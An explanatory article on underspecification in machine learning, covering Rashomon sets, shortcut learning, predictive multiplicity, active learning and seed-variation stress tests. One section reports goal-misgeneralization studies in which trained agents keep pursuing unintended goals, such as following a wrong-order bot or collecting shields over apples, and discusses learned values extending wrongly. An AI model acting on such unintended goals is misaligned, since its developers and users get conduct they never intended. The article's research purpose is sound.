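# Underspecified training data and the training of disagreeing models to expose ambiguous generalization

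## When training data fit more than one rule

In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may still behave differently on other kinds of inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 holds for x = 3 and y = 7, but also for x = 900 and y = −890, so finding x requires more information.

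In the simplest case, training starts from labeled examples, such as pictures paired with the correct answers. A program adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, until the model's outputs match those answers. The developers then test the model on held-out data, which are examples they randomly set aside before training. Because the split was random, both sets come from the same distribution, a source that produces each kind of input with a certain frequency. A good held-out score is therefore decent evidence about how the model will perform on future inputs from that source. It is much weaker evidence about off-distribution inputs, the kinds that the training distribution never or almost never produces.

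Here, a hypothesis is one rule from inputs to outputs that fits the training data. In practice it is one trained model, or one of several output layers ("heads") on top of a shared model. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example with at least three hypotheses in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons, which were smaller, appeared only in the other two. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each give a rule that fits these images. The held-out images had the same patterns, so testing on them could not distinguish the three rules. The network had learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

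Location and shape fit the labels equally well, so the model's use of location came from its inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to one hypothesis rather than another that also fits the data. It includes the model's architecture, any earlier training on other data (pretraining) and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Here the architecture mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

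Polynomials show the same thing more simply. Suppose three data points lie on the line y = x, at x = 0, 1 and 2. The curve y = x + c·x(x−1)(x−2) passes through all three for every value of c. At x = 3 it gives 3 if c is 0, 9 if c is 1, and 603 if c is 100. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a fitting procedure that penalizes higher powers of x more heavily, so it picks the straight line, or something very near it, when the data allow one. Wilson argues that a soft preference like this for simple solutions is a large part of why big neural networks generalize as well as they do. That seems right, but the preference doesn't help when the unintended rule is the simpler one, as location probably was for the star-and-moon network.

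How a model generalizes can also depend on its seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model six times with different seeds. The word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobook recordings, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The model with the best held-out score had the highest error rate on that collection.

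### The near-optimal set

The idea has a short formal statement. Let P be the training distribution and F the class of models under consideration. The risk of a model f is its average loss on examples drawn from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where ℓ is a measure of how wrong the output f(x) is when the correct answer is y. For a small tolerance ε, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the near-optimal set as

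F_ε = {f in F : R(f) ≤ ε}.

Many authors call this the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. They usually measure ε from the error of the best model in the class rather than from zero, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) do in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The two definitions are the same when that error is zero.

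Held-out accuracy cannot identify the intended member of this set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, so each member is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from P. Wherever two members f and g disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most a share 2ε of inputs. With ε = 0.001 and a held-out set of 10,000 images, the expected number of images on which f and g differ is at most 20. With ε = 0 the expected number is zero, and a larger held-out set would not help because it comes from the same source.

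The bound holds only for inputs drawn from P. On an input that P never produces, f and g can give any answers. They can also be wrong on inputs that P produces rarely. If some kind of input makes up one in 10,000 of the distribution, a model can get every instance wrong and still have an error rate of 0.0001, which is within a tolerance of 0.001.

A set of near-optimal models is a problem when its members disagree on inputs that somebody cares about, whatever its size. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 models, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer models near the best score than varying the data order did, but those fewer models disagreed more on individual inputs.

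### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical classifier trained on pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The classifier then fails to recognize cows on a beach. A few of the training pictures contradict the rule of classifying by background. In Lee and colleagues' version, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a classifier that looks only at the background makes no mistakes in training. In complete correlation, as here, the intended feature and another feature always agree in the training data, so the labels fit both equally well.

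| Picture | In the training data? | Rule by animal | Rule by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

Both rules have zero error on the training distribution, so both belong to the near-optimal set even at ε = 0. They always give opposite answers on the last two rows. A developer who trains one classifier sees a perfect held-out score and no sign that another rule would have scored the same. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) criticizes the standard practice of training a single model because it hides this ambiguity.

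Lee and colleagues point out that labeling one cow in the desert would resolve the ambiguity. That is true if the two rules in the table are the only candidates, but at least two more fit the training data perfectly. One answers "cow" whenever the picture contains a cow or grass, and the other answers "cow" only when it contains both. The label on the desert cow eliminates the background rule and the "both" rule, but the animal rule and the "either" rule remain tied until someone labels a camel on grass. Whether a real network would ever learn the "either" rule depends on its inductive bias. With twenty unseen kinds of picture and two possible answers for each, over a million rules fit the training data, so a handful of labels is enough only after something else has narrowed the list.

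### When the data reward the wrong feature

In the cow example, a model could learn the animal rule without losing any training accuracy. With some other training sets, the intended rule gives lower training accuracy than an unintended one. D'Amour and colleagues call the resulting failures structural and distinguish them from failures of underspecification.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a clear example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether a digit is below 5, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green. The color matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training produced models with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, far below guessing. A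 model that saw only grayscale images scored about 73% on both. Ignoring color therefore lowers training accuracy by about 14 points, so a procedure that minimizes training error will use the color.

Something similar seems to have happened in dermatology. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they photograph it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, on 130 lesions with and without such marks. Its specificity, the share of the 107 benign moles that it correctly classified as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when the ink was present. According to D'Amour and colleagues, this counts as structural because the ink records a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information that the photograph lacks, so the best possible predictor on such training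 data has to use the ink.

Training several models that differ only in their seed gives a rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If the data reward the wrong feature, the models should all fail in the same way. They did in the colored-digit experiment, where test accuracy over ten runs was 17.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the data fit more than one rule, D'Amour and colleagues expect the models to behave differently from one another, and their experiments look for this. When models with equal held-out scores differ on data from outside the training distribution, that is good evidence of underspecification. Uniform failure proves little, because a strong inductive bias can push every run toward the same shortcut even when the data fit another rule equally well. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason why simply training many models does not find the alternative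 rules, and why they train models to disagree.

The distinction also limits what a search among near-optimal models can find. On the colored digits, the shape rule has an error rate of 25%, against about 15% for the color rule, so the search would miss the shape rule unless its tolerance for extra error were very loose. Learning the shape rule requires different data or a different training objective.

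### From animals to values

Everything so far also applies when the output is a judgment about an outcome, such as that it is good, bad, or worth bringing about, rather than the name of an animal.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the startup Aligned AI, gives a similar example. Developers train a system on footage of happy humans to show it what they want more of. The system could learn the goal "make humans happy" or the goal "make videos of happy humans", because every training clip fits both. A happy person whom nobody films satisfies only the first goal, and a convincing clip with no person behind it satisfies only the second. These cases distinguish the two goals in the same way that the cow on sand and the camel on grass distinguish the rules in that example.

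Armstrong adds that the video goal is more compatible with such training than the human one. That could be because the system has only received footage, and if some of the smiling people on film are miserable actors, the labels match the video goal and not the human one. With enough such clips, the data no longer fit both goals equally well, and the example becomes a structural failure, like the violet ink. It is a clean case of underspecification only if everyone who looks happy in the footage is happy.

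The extension of a learned value is the set of verdicts it gives on situations its training examples do not cover. A value extends wrongly when these verdicts differ from the ones its developers intended. This can happen without any mistake in training. The learned value and the intended one may give the same verdicts on all familiar cases, so every training verdict can be correct, the held-out score can be perfect, and a person who inspects the model's behavior on those cases can find nothing to object to.

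*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent still navigated obstacles competently and kept following the bot, even though it could observe its own score becoming more and more negative. Training had rewarded only correct visits, but because the expert used the right order, following it earned the same reward as following the rule "visit the spheres in the right order".

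A model can also learn an unintended rule when the intended one fits the training data slightly better. In a second experiment from the same work, an agent collected apples, which earned reward, and shields, which earned no reward but protected it from monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often outlived the monsters and kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues note that training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart but put too little pressure on the agent to use it. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, did not have this problem.

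The researchers could apply that fix because they knew which situation was missing. The missing pictures of cows and camels are also easy to identify and label. Both steps are harder for values. Nobody has a list of the situations that a deployed system will meet but its training did not cover, and people may disagree about the right verdict in some of them, or may not have formed one. Geirhos and colleagues note that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, though everyone agrees in the stars and moons example.

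This problem affects current language models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists underdetermined training data as one reason post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's conduct, can fail to instill the right motivations. Anthropic has also shown two models drawing different values from identical fine-tuning examples. The question here is whether developers could use this ambiguity by training several models that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, so that they could see before deployment the different ways a learned value might extend to new situations.

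## Early proposals for machines that notice an ambiguous concept, 2001 to 2016

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that one data set can support many equally good models, and illustrated it with linear regression. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses only five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five. One equation will have the smallest error, but many others usually come within 1% of it, and they can use quite different variables. Which equation comes out best is close to an accident, so it is an unreliable guide to which variables matter.

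Breiman saw the same thing in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a very different decision tree (a model that classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions) with almost the same test error. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different initial weights, it reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. One fix Breiman suggested was to average many competing models. That can improve accuracy, but it hides the disagreement that could reveal an ambiguity.

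### Counting conflicting predictions

Breiman worried that equally accurate models explain the data differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, looked at the predictions themselves. They speak of predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same case. They measure it across the near-optimal set, against a baseline model h₀, which is normally the most accurate one:

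- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with h₀.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with h₀.

Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ widely. For example, suppose 100 points lie at the corners of a square, 25 at each, with two opposite corners positive and the other two negative. A classifier that draws one straight line can get at most three corners right, and four classifiers do so, each wrong about a different corner. If one of the four is the baseline, each of the others disagrees with it on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. Together, the others disagree with it on every point, so the ambiguity is 100%.

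Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly for linear classifiers on data about rearrests in the United States. The best classifier had an error rate of 32.7%. Among classifiers within one percentage point of it, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. They then trained 1,100 classifiers with different penalties on large weights, which takes less computation, and found ambiguity of only 10% and discrepancy of only 7%. So a large batch of models that mostly agree is weak evidence that the data allow only one answer.

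More recent results suggest that the number of models matters less than how they vary. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, compared 500 decision trees with the more than two million near-optimal trees found by an exhaustive search on a version of the same rearrest data. Ambiguity was 0.48 for the small set and 0.52 for the full one. On artificial data where the outcome was a coin flip in half of the cases, 200 trees trained on random resamples estimated the conflict well, while 10,000 trees trained on one fixed sample substantially underestimated it.

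Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, similarly report that fairly small ensembles of fine-tuned language models flagged nearly the same cases for human review as the whole set of near-optimal models. They add that models can agree and still all be wrong.

These measures are of limited use here because they count disagreements only on familiar kinds of data. In the cow and camel example, both are zero at ε = 0, and someone has to look at pictures that are not in the data to find the conflict between the two rules.

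### "Which of these did you mean?"

Around 2015, researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with their operators' interests, proposed that systems should themselves detect when their training data left a concept ambiguous. Yudkowsky (2015) poses the problem as a riddle in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the website Arbital. A red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry have something in common that a yellow carrot lacks. Are they "red fruits" or "red objects"?

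The page's main example is an old fable about a neural network meant to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, and the network learned to tell sunny from cloudy. A person looking at the same photographs might see that the labels could mean tanks, sunshine, or just brightness. The person could then ask which one the labeler meant, or draw new pictures that fit some of these meanings but not others.

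In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) included "inductive ambiguity identification" among eight research topics in an agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They took the name from an earlier MIRI agenda. The aim was to train systems that detect when the training data leave an answer badly underdetermined, and that consult a person only then. They argued that because human values are complex and depend on context, a system would have to learn them from examples, and would need a way to recognize when those examples don't settle the answer.

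In their version of the story, the Soviet tanks are in sunshine and the American tanks are under clouds. The tank story may never have happened, but they also relay one from the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, which made microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier learned to sort the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

### Eliminating hypotheses with questions

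One existing tool for this was active learning, in which the learning program chooses the examples that a person labels. The program starts with a list of hypotheses and deletes those that contradict the labels it has. It then looks for an input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, and a person labels that input. The program deletes the hypotheses that got it wrong and repeats this until the remaining ones all agree.

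Suppose that in the training photographs all the American tanks stand in dim light among trees, and all the Soviet tanks stand in bright light in open fields. The program has to learn when to answer "American", and H contains eight rules. Seven of them answer "American" when at least one feature on a short list is present:

- an American tank
- dim light
- trees
- an American tank or dim light
- an American tank or trees
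- dim light or trees
- any of the three

The eighth answers "American" only when all three features are present. All eight rules fit the training data perfectly.

| Photograph the program asks about | Person's answer | Surviving rules |
|---|---|---|
| American tank, bright light, open field | American | American tank; American tank or dim light; American tank or trees; any of the three |
| Soviet tank, dim light, open field | not American | American tank; American tank or trees |
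| Soviet tank, bright light, trees | not American | American tank |

Each answer halves the list, so three questions reduce eight rules to one. In general, if every question splits the remaining hypotheses evenly, about log₂|H| questions are enough, or 20 for a million hypotheses. Uneven splits require somewhat more questions. If each answer eliminates at least a third of the remaining hypotheses, a million hypotheses take about 35 questions.

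Correct answers never eliminate the intended rule, so if that rule was on the list, it is the one that remains. This is a much stronger guarantee than a good score on held-out data, because it also covers inputs from outside the training distribution.

Active learning needs a supply of inputs to choose from. In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, inputs arrive one after another. The program answers only when all the hypotheses consistent with earlier labels give the same answer. Otherwise it outputs the symbol ⊥, and a person supplies the label. If the intended rule is among the remaining hypotheses, any answer the program gives must be right. With reliable labels, the label supplied after each ⊥ eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a program that starts with the eight tank rules will output ⊥ at most seven times.

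This suited MIRI because Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that eventually make no significant mistakes. They rejected another method that guarantees its suggestions will include the right answer about 95% of the time, because even one error could be highly undesirable.

### What the guarantee depends on

The result depends on whether H includes the concept the person has in mind. Suppose the person in the example cares about American tanks in working order, but H doesn't include that concept and every photograph in the table shows a working tank. The program settles on the rule "American tank" and stops querying the person, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. It would be better if the program ruled out every hypothesis, because then somebody would at least know that the list was wrong.

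The assumption that the intended rule is on the list is called realizability. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of a talk by Taylor, calls this assumption unrealistic because the universe is too big to be one of anybody's hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple classes, such as small finite lists. A 2011 variant of KWIK tolerates some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even for linear rules.

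A longer list is more likely to contain the intended rule, but choosing from it takes more questions. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of photograph, and the training data include labels for two of them. That leaves 64 possible rules. The three answers in the table would reduce these to eight, which differ only on photographs with exactly two of the features. Choosing among the eight would take three more labels.

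The number of questions can grow very large when the class of rules is very general. A class that contains every computable rule contains the intended rule h and, for each possible input, a rule that matches h everywhere except on that input. Asking about an input then rules out only the rule that differs from h there. With a million possible inputs, that means a million questions rather than 20. A preference for simple rules would help, since rules with an exception take longer to describe, but it would also favor a rule that detects brightness over one that detects tanks.

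A person must also be able to answer the questions, which is easy when they are about photographs of tanks. Questions about values are harder because people may disagree, and because a short description of an outcome may leave out details that the right answer depends on.

Another way to get a manageable list of hypotheses is to select those that fit the data well. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) does this with near-optimal decision trees. The program keeps one tree from each group that makes identical predictions, then requests a label for the example on which the remaining trees disagree most. As labels were added, the number of distinct prediction patterns fell toward a few, even though the total number of trees usually kept growing. The method improved accuracy by up to 20% over a standard committee of trees on one of five data sets.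 However, the queried examples came from the same data sets as the training examples, so the experiments don't show whether the method would find a conflict like the cow on sand.

### Finding the second idea

Yudkowsky doubted that detecting an ambiguity is the same problem as querying an oracle (a source of correct labels). In his example, a program learning to recognize tanks would probably learn brightness first, because it is such a simple concept. The program might then look for the exact boundary by showing the user random pixels at intermediate levels of brightness. The user, not understanding the purpose of these images, would answer "not a tank" every time, and the program would soon conclude that only very bright pictures count as tanks.

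H here contains only brightness thresholds. Elimination can reduce a thousand of them to one in about ten questions, but none of them involves tank type. If tank type is on the list too, a single photograph of an American tank on a sunny day eliminates the brightness rule, as Taylor and colleagues point out. The two problems therefore seem to be different, because elimination starts with a list of plausible ideas, while Yudkowsky was asking how a program could come up with the second idea on that list.

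A commenter on the Arbital page thought that this wouldn't be hard for a moderately sophisticated reasoner, which could predict what a person would say about two competing classifications. The commenter saw the difficulty as getting the system to care about the answer. The reply was that a system may still be using induction to learn what a "user" is or wants, so it can't rely on that understanding at every step. The commenter agreed, but added that easier inferences could guide harder ones later. The commenter's objection seems stronger the more a system already understands about people before it learns the concept.

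One of Yudkowsky's brief suggestions was to generate random examples of the learned concept and test whether another program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. Generated pictures of bright, empty fields would be easy to tell from photographs of tanks, which would show that the real examples share something the learned concept leaves out. But the real examples may also share many irrelevant features, such as film grain.

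Yudkowsky also suggested blocking the concept that the program has already learned, training it again, and seeing whether it can learn something substantially different. He didn't specify how to block a concept or how to measure whether the next one is different enough. Neural-network methods began to supply these details in 2021 by training models to disagree.

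## Identically trained models that behave differently, 2019 to 2020

Researchers measured how much ordinary models disagree with each other before they began deliberately training models to disagree. The main experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used models that are small by today's standards, but later studies of reward models and language models follow the same design.

### One hundred copies of BERT

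In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text and released in 2018. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labeled examples of one task, which was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs. They repeated the fine-tuning 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

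Judging by their results on held-out pairs, it would hardly matter which of the 100 models a developer used. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave different labels on only 6.9% of the pairs on average, although models with error rates of about 16% could disagree on up to 32%.

The researchers then ran the same models on HANS, a test of syntax from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). HANS checks whether a model uses grammar or one of three shortcuts. The broadest shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. The other two apply only when those words are consecutive or form a complete grammatical unit. The broadest shortcut is right that "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" entails "The nurse thanked the pilot", but wrong that "The nurse thanked the pilot" entails "The pilot thanked the nurse". HANS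 has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 30 patterns. The shortcuts work for half of the patterns and fail for the other half, and random guessing would score 50%.

Where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% for the worst of the 100 models to 55% for the best. The individual patterns varied even more:

| Pattern | Example where the second sentence doesn't follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
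|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The nurse thanked the pilot. / The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse near the pilot saw the cooks. / The cooks saw the pilot. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The cooks met the nurse who the pilot called. / The nurse met the pilot. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The cooks thanked the nurse and the pilot. / The nurse thanked the pilot. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
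| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot. / The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The intended rule fits the MNLI training data slightly better than the word-overlap shortcut does. In their work on HANS, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the first sentence, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. The held-out scores of the 100 models spanned 1.2 points, so a difference that small would not be noticeable.

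McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many equally attractive points of low error, and that the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap patterns and those that failed lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. This suggests that the runs learned different rules rather than noisy versions of one rule.

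The size of the spread needs some care, though. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several language models ten times each and found the same pattern of stable ordinary scores and unstable HANS scores. They then split the variance in accuracy into two parts. Let C_i be 1 if a model gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. Over N examples,

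Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) [Σ Var(C_i) + 2 Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)].

The first sum is the variance that would remain if each example varied independently between runs, and the second is the variance from examples that change together. For BERT on HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, but the first sum alone would give only 0.10. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from groups of similar sentences changing together, so a thousand sentences from one pattern are closer to one observation than to a thousand. But such sentences should also change together if the runs follow different rules.

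### The protocol

D'Amour and colleagues, a team of 40 mostly from Google, applied this kind of experiment to a wide range of systems, including some designed for medical use. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Train several models, changing only the seed or another small choice in the training procedure.
2. Confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal, so that all of them count as members of the near-optimal set.
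3. Run stress tests, which probe a practically important property that the held-out score doesn't measure.

They used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides the ordinary test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them. It needs no new data and can reveal differences that the average score hides. A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as pixelated photographs or images from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output changes.

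### An epidemic with two forecasts

One of the team's simpler examples is an epidemic forecast. They generated the data from the very model that they then fitted, so the only difficulty was to recover its parameters. This model, called SIR, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

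where β measures how quickly the disease spreads and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day.

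The two pairs lead to very different epidemics. Infections peak when dI/dt = 0, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). At that point the infected share of the population is

1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

The product βD is 1.2 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so the first forecast peaks with 1.5% of the population infected at once and the second peaks with 30%.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, the length of time patients stay infectious. Drawing that starting value from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts. More early case counts would hardly reduce this dependence, but a study of patients could by measuring D directly. The team notes that epidemiologists use such outside information in the models that inform policy.

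### Ordinary and stress tests side by side

The team found the same problem in each of the larger systems they examined. These are some of their results:

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% accuracy on pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT image classifiers | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% accuracy on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
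| 100 BERT models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with job gender statistics from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with job gender statistics from 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 5 models that predict kidney injury | Best and worst scores 0.21 points apart | Best and worst scores 0.53 points apart |

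The image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. ResNet-50 was a common baseline, and BiT was a larger model first trained on a much bigger collection. The extra training made BiT far more accurate on every stress test in the study, but accuracy still varied between identically trained copies. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 0.8 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 1.9 for BiT.

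Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the ResNet-50 models all had about 26% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. But pairs of them gave different answers on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same types of object. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the models are usually wrong on ObjectNet and can give different wrong answers.

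The BERT experiment used contrastive tests for many professions. For doctors, the researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and measured how much more similar a model rated one pair than the other. In some models this gap closely followed the percentage of women in each profession in US labor statistics, and in others only loosely. The team had pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On both these tests and HANS, models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so some of the difference was already present before fine-tuning.

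The medical imaging results are less clear-cut. The team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the models assigned similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but not on the new one. The team also trained ten models to classify skin conditions, and their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. Only one of the four skin types showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence after four comparisons.

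The kidney models use hospital records to predict whether a patient will develop an acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors order more blood tests for patients they are worried about, often at unusual hours, so the timing of a test reflects the hospital's routines as well as the patient's condition. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The table shows scores for predictions between midnight and 6 a.m. from five models that differ only in their seed. The spread between the models' scores was larger on the altered records but still small. Their individual decisions differed more. When the researchers compared two of these models, most of the decisions that changed on the altered records were for different patients or times in each model.

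Researchers still use this design in medical imaging. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) studies 1,500 models trained in groups of 50, where the models within each group differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to a statistical model of false claims that one medical-imaging model outperforms another. With this variation included, such a claim needs more evidence.

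### Why the spread matters more than the drop

Most of these stress tests lowered the average score as well as widening the spread, but the drop alone is weak evidence of underspecification. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 20% on heavily pixelated images, but pixelation destroys information, so even an ideal model might do worse. A drop could also be a structural failure, like the one with the violet ink.

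A spread in scores among identically trained models rules out these explanations for at least part of the failure. If one model scores 0% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and another with the same architecture, training data and held-out accuracy scores 66%, then neither the data nor the architecture made the first model's score inevitable. Training could have produced a better model without losing held-out accuracy. The 66% score doesn't show that any run learned the intended rule, since it is not far above guessing.

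This argument requires the differences between runs to be real. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and divided the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the other. So when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, the differences in accuracy between runs were almost entirely due to chance in which images were tested. Jordan also found that the runs differed substantially in true accuracy when the test data came from a different distribution.

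D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the held-out score predicts the stress score. If it did, the models would not be equivalent, and a developer could pick the one with the best held-out score. The held-out score was usually a poor predictor. For the 100 BERT models they fine-tuned on MNLI, the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07. Some correlations were higher, such as about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors. Different stress tests were also usually only weakly correlated with one another, so a model that passes one may well fail another.

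### What the team recommended

The team mainly recommends adding requirements until the training procedure can no longer return an unsuitable model. They suggest that developers write stress tests that match the intended use, then select or constrain models accordingly. In a later commentary, *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) also recommends better data collection.

If the problem is underspecification, such requirements should not reduce held-out accuracy, because some near-optimal models already satisfy them. The kidney study gives some support for this, since a model trained without time-of-day information did just as well on the ordinary test.

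The team is less enthusiastic about averaging the predictions of many models, which Breiman had suggested. Averaging improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on pixelated images the average of all 50 ResNet-50 models never did as well as the best single model. D'Amour also points out that averaging contradictory causal models that fit the same data rarely gives the right answer. In the epidemic forecasts, for example, a peak halfway between 1.5% and 30% would match neither epidemic.

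These remedies work best when somebody can name the property that matters. The researchers tested a new camera and the time of day because they knew how hospitals work. Knowing what to test is harder with learned values.

### Agreement between seeds is weak evidence

A developer could try to avoid this difficulty by training many models with different seeds and looking for any input on which they disagree, but the data may not have settled the question even if the models always agree. D'Amour and colleagues describe their own method as conservative and say that it underestimates the problem because seeds are only one of many arbitrary choices in training.

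Suppose a second rule fits the data as well as the first, and each training run returns it with probability p. The probability that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1 and ten runs, this is 35%, so agreement among ten models is poor evidence against even a fairly common alternative. Agreement among a hundred models is good evidence that p is below about 3%. But p depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. A rule can fit every training example and still have a p of practically zero because the algorithm's inductive bias leads to another rule. Apicella and colleagues similarly note that their pools of 100 models contain only the near-optimal models that their training procedures could reach.

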